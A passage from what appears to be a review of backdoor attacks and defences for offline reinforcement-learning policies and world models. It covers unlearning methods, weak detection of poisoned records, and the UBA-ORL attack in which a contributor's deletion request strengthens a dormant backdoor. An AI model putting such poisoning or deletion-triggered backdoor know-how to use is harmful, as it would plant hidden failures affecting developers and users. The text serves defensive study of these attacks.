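*ADE* (He and Zhang, 2026) instead removes the response to the trigger by direct calculation. It works with world models, which are networks trained on offline data to predict what will happen next so that a controller can plan with them. During the original training, the method stores running totals that summarise the inputs to certain layers. Subtracting the poisoned records' contribution gives the totals for the kept data. The method then finds input directions that appear in the poisoned records but barely in the kept ones, and shrinks the layers' response to them.

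In the two-weight policy, z would be such a direction, so the calculation would set b close to zero and leave w unchanged. He and Zhang report that their method removed triggers on Half-Cheetah and Hopper 4.4 times faster than fine-tuning. But a world model with a memory can carry the effect of a poisoned record forward, so they also have to treat the rest of that record's episode as affected.

For comparison, one defence leaves the policy's weights unchanged and cleans the observations before the policy receives them. It raised BAFFLE's triggered returns in 25 of 32 combinations of algorithm and task, but rarely restored them fully.

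All the unlearning methods depend on finding the poisoned records, which is difficult. BAFFLE tested activation clustering, which groups records by the network's internal response to them, on Hopper. On average, it found 17.3% of the poisoned records, and only 10.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned. If 10% of a dataset were poisoned, picking records at random would do about as well. Deleting every flagged record would remove about a sixth of the data and lower the poisoning rate only from 10% to 9.9%.

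### When deletion strengthens a backdoor

Removing the wrong records can strengthen a backdoor. In their UBA-ORL experiments, Wang and colleagues showed that someone who contributes data can leave a backdoor that is weak after normal training but becomes stronger when the data provider grants a request to delete some of those records. A deletion request that looks like an ordinary privacy request can therefore activate a backdoor.

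Wang and colleagues tested six combinations of task and algorithm. Before the provider deleted the requested records, ten consecutive triggered steps reduced the return by an average of 10%. After the provider deleted them and retrained from scratch on the remaining data, the average reduction was 34%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen clean trajectories had much less effect. TrajDeleter also activated the backdoor in all three combinations where they tried it, increasing the reduction by between 14 and 36 percentage points.

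Some of these increases come from changes in performance without the trigger. For BCQ on Walker2D, the return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654, while the triggered return fell only from 1,822 to 1,777. Most of the apparent activation is therefore an improvement that disappeared when the trigger was shown. For TD3+BC on Hopper, the return without the trigger hardly changed, but the triggered return fell from 3,473 to 2,703.

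The attack requires the provider to delete one batch of a contributor's data while keeping another. A provider asked to do this could therefore remove all of that contributor's data, or at least check their other records before retraining. Testing ordinary performance before and after the deletion would not be enough, because the backdoor might change the policy's return only when the trigger is present.

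### Retraining on trusted data

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor only if the new training data contain no poisoned records. The UBA-ORL policies still had backdoors after full retraining because poisoned records remained in the dataset. A published checksum can show that a downloaded file is the one its provider released, but it gives no protection if the provider poisoned the file.

A policy retrained on trusted data from newly initialised weights cannot learn the link between the trigger and the bad action, so retraining is the benchmark for other methods. They should be compared with the retrained policy's return when the trigger is present, because false sensor readings can slightly lower the return even of a policy with no backdoor.

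The word "retraining" can also mean further training of the old weights, which does not offer the same assurance. Yu and colleagues tested "direct retraining" as a defence. On Breakout, the retrained agent scored 435 without the trigger and 309 with it. Such a large gap would be surprising in an agent that had started from new weights and never encountered the backdoor, so they may have continued training the poisoned weights.

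Retraining is practical for small policies. In the TrajDeleter experiments, it took between 199 and 223 minutes per policy, compared with less than four minutes for fine-tuning or unlearning. A developer with enough trusted data to train a good Hopper policy has little reason to try to repair a poisoned one instead of retraining.

When trusted data are scarce, a retrained policy may perform worse than the fine-tuned one. The developer can measure that loss by running the policy without a trigger, but can't measure a remaining backdoor without knowing its trigger. Retraining is therefore the better choice when the lower clean return is still acceptable and a hidden failure would be dangerous. To get more from limited data, the developer could also use the teacher from *TMT*, training a new network to copy the poisoned policy's actions on trusted, trigger-free observations. This would need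 no recorded actions or rewards and would transfer none of the old weights.

Most users could not retrain a model as large as OpenVLA from scratch. If they suspect only the data they used to adapt the model, they can return to the base model and adapt it again with trusted demonstrations. If they suspect the base model, they need a different one from a source they trust.
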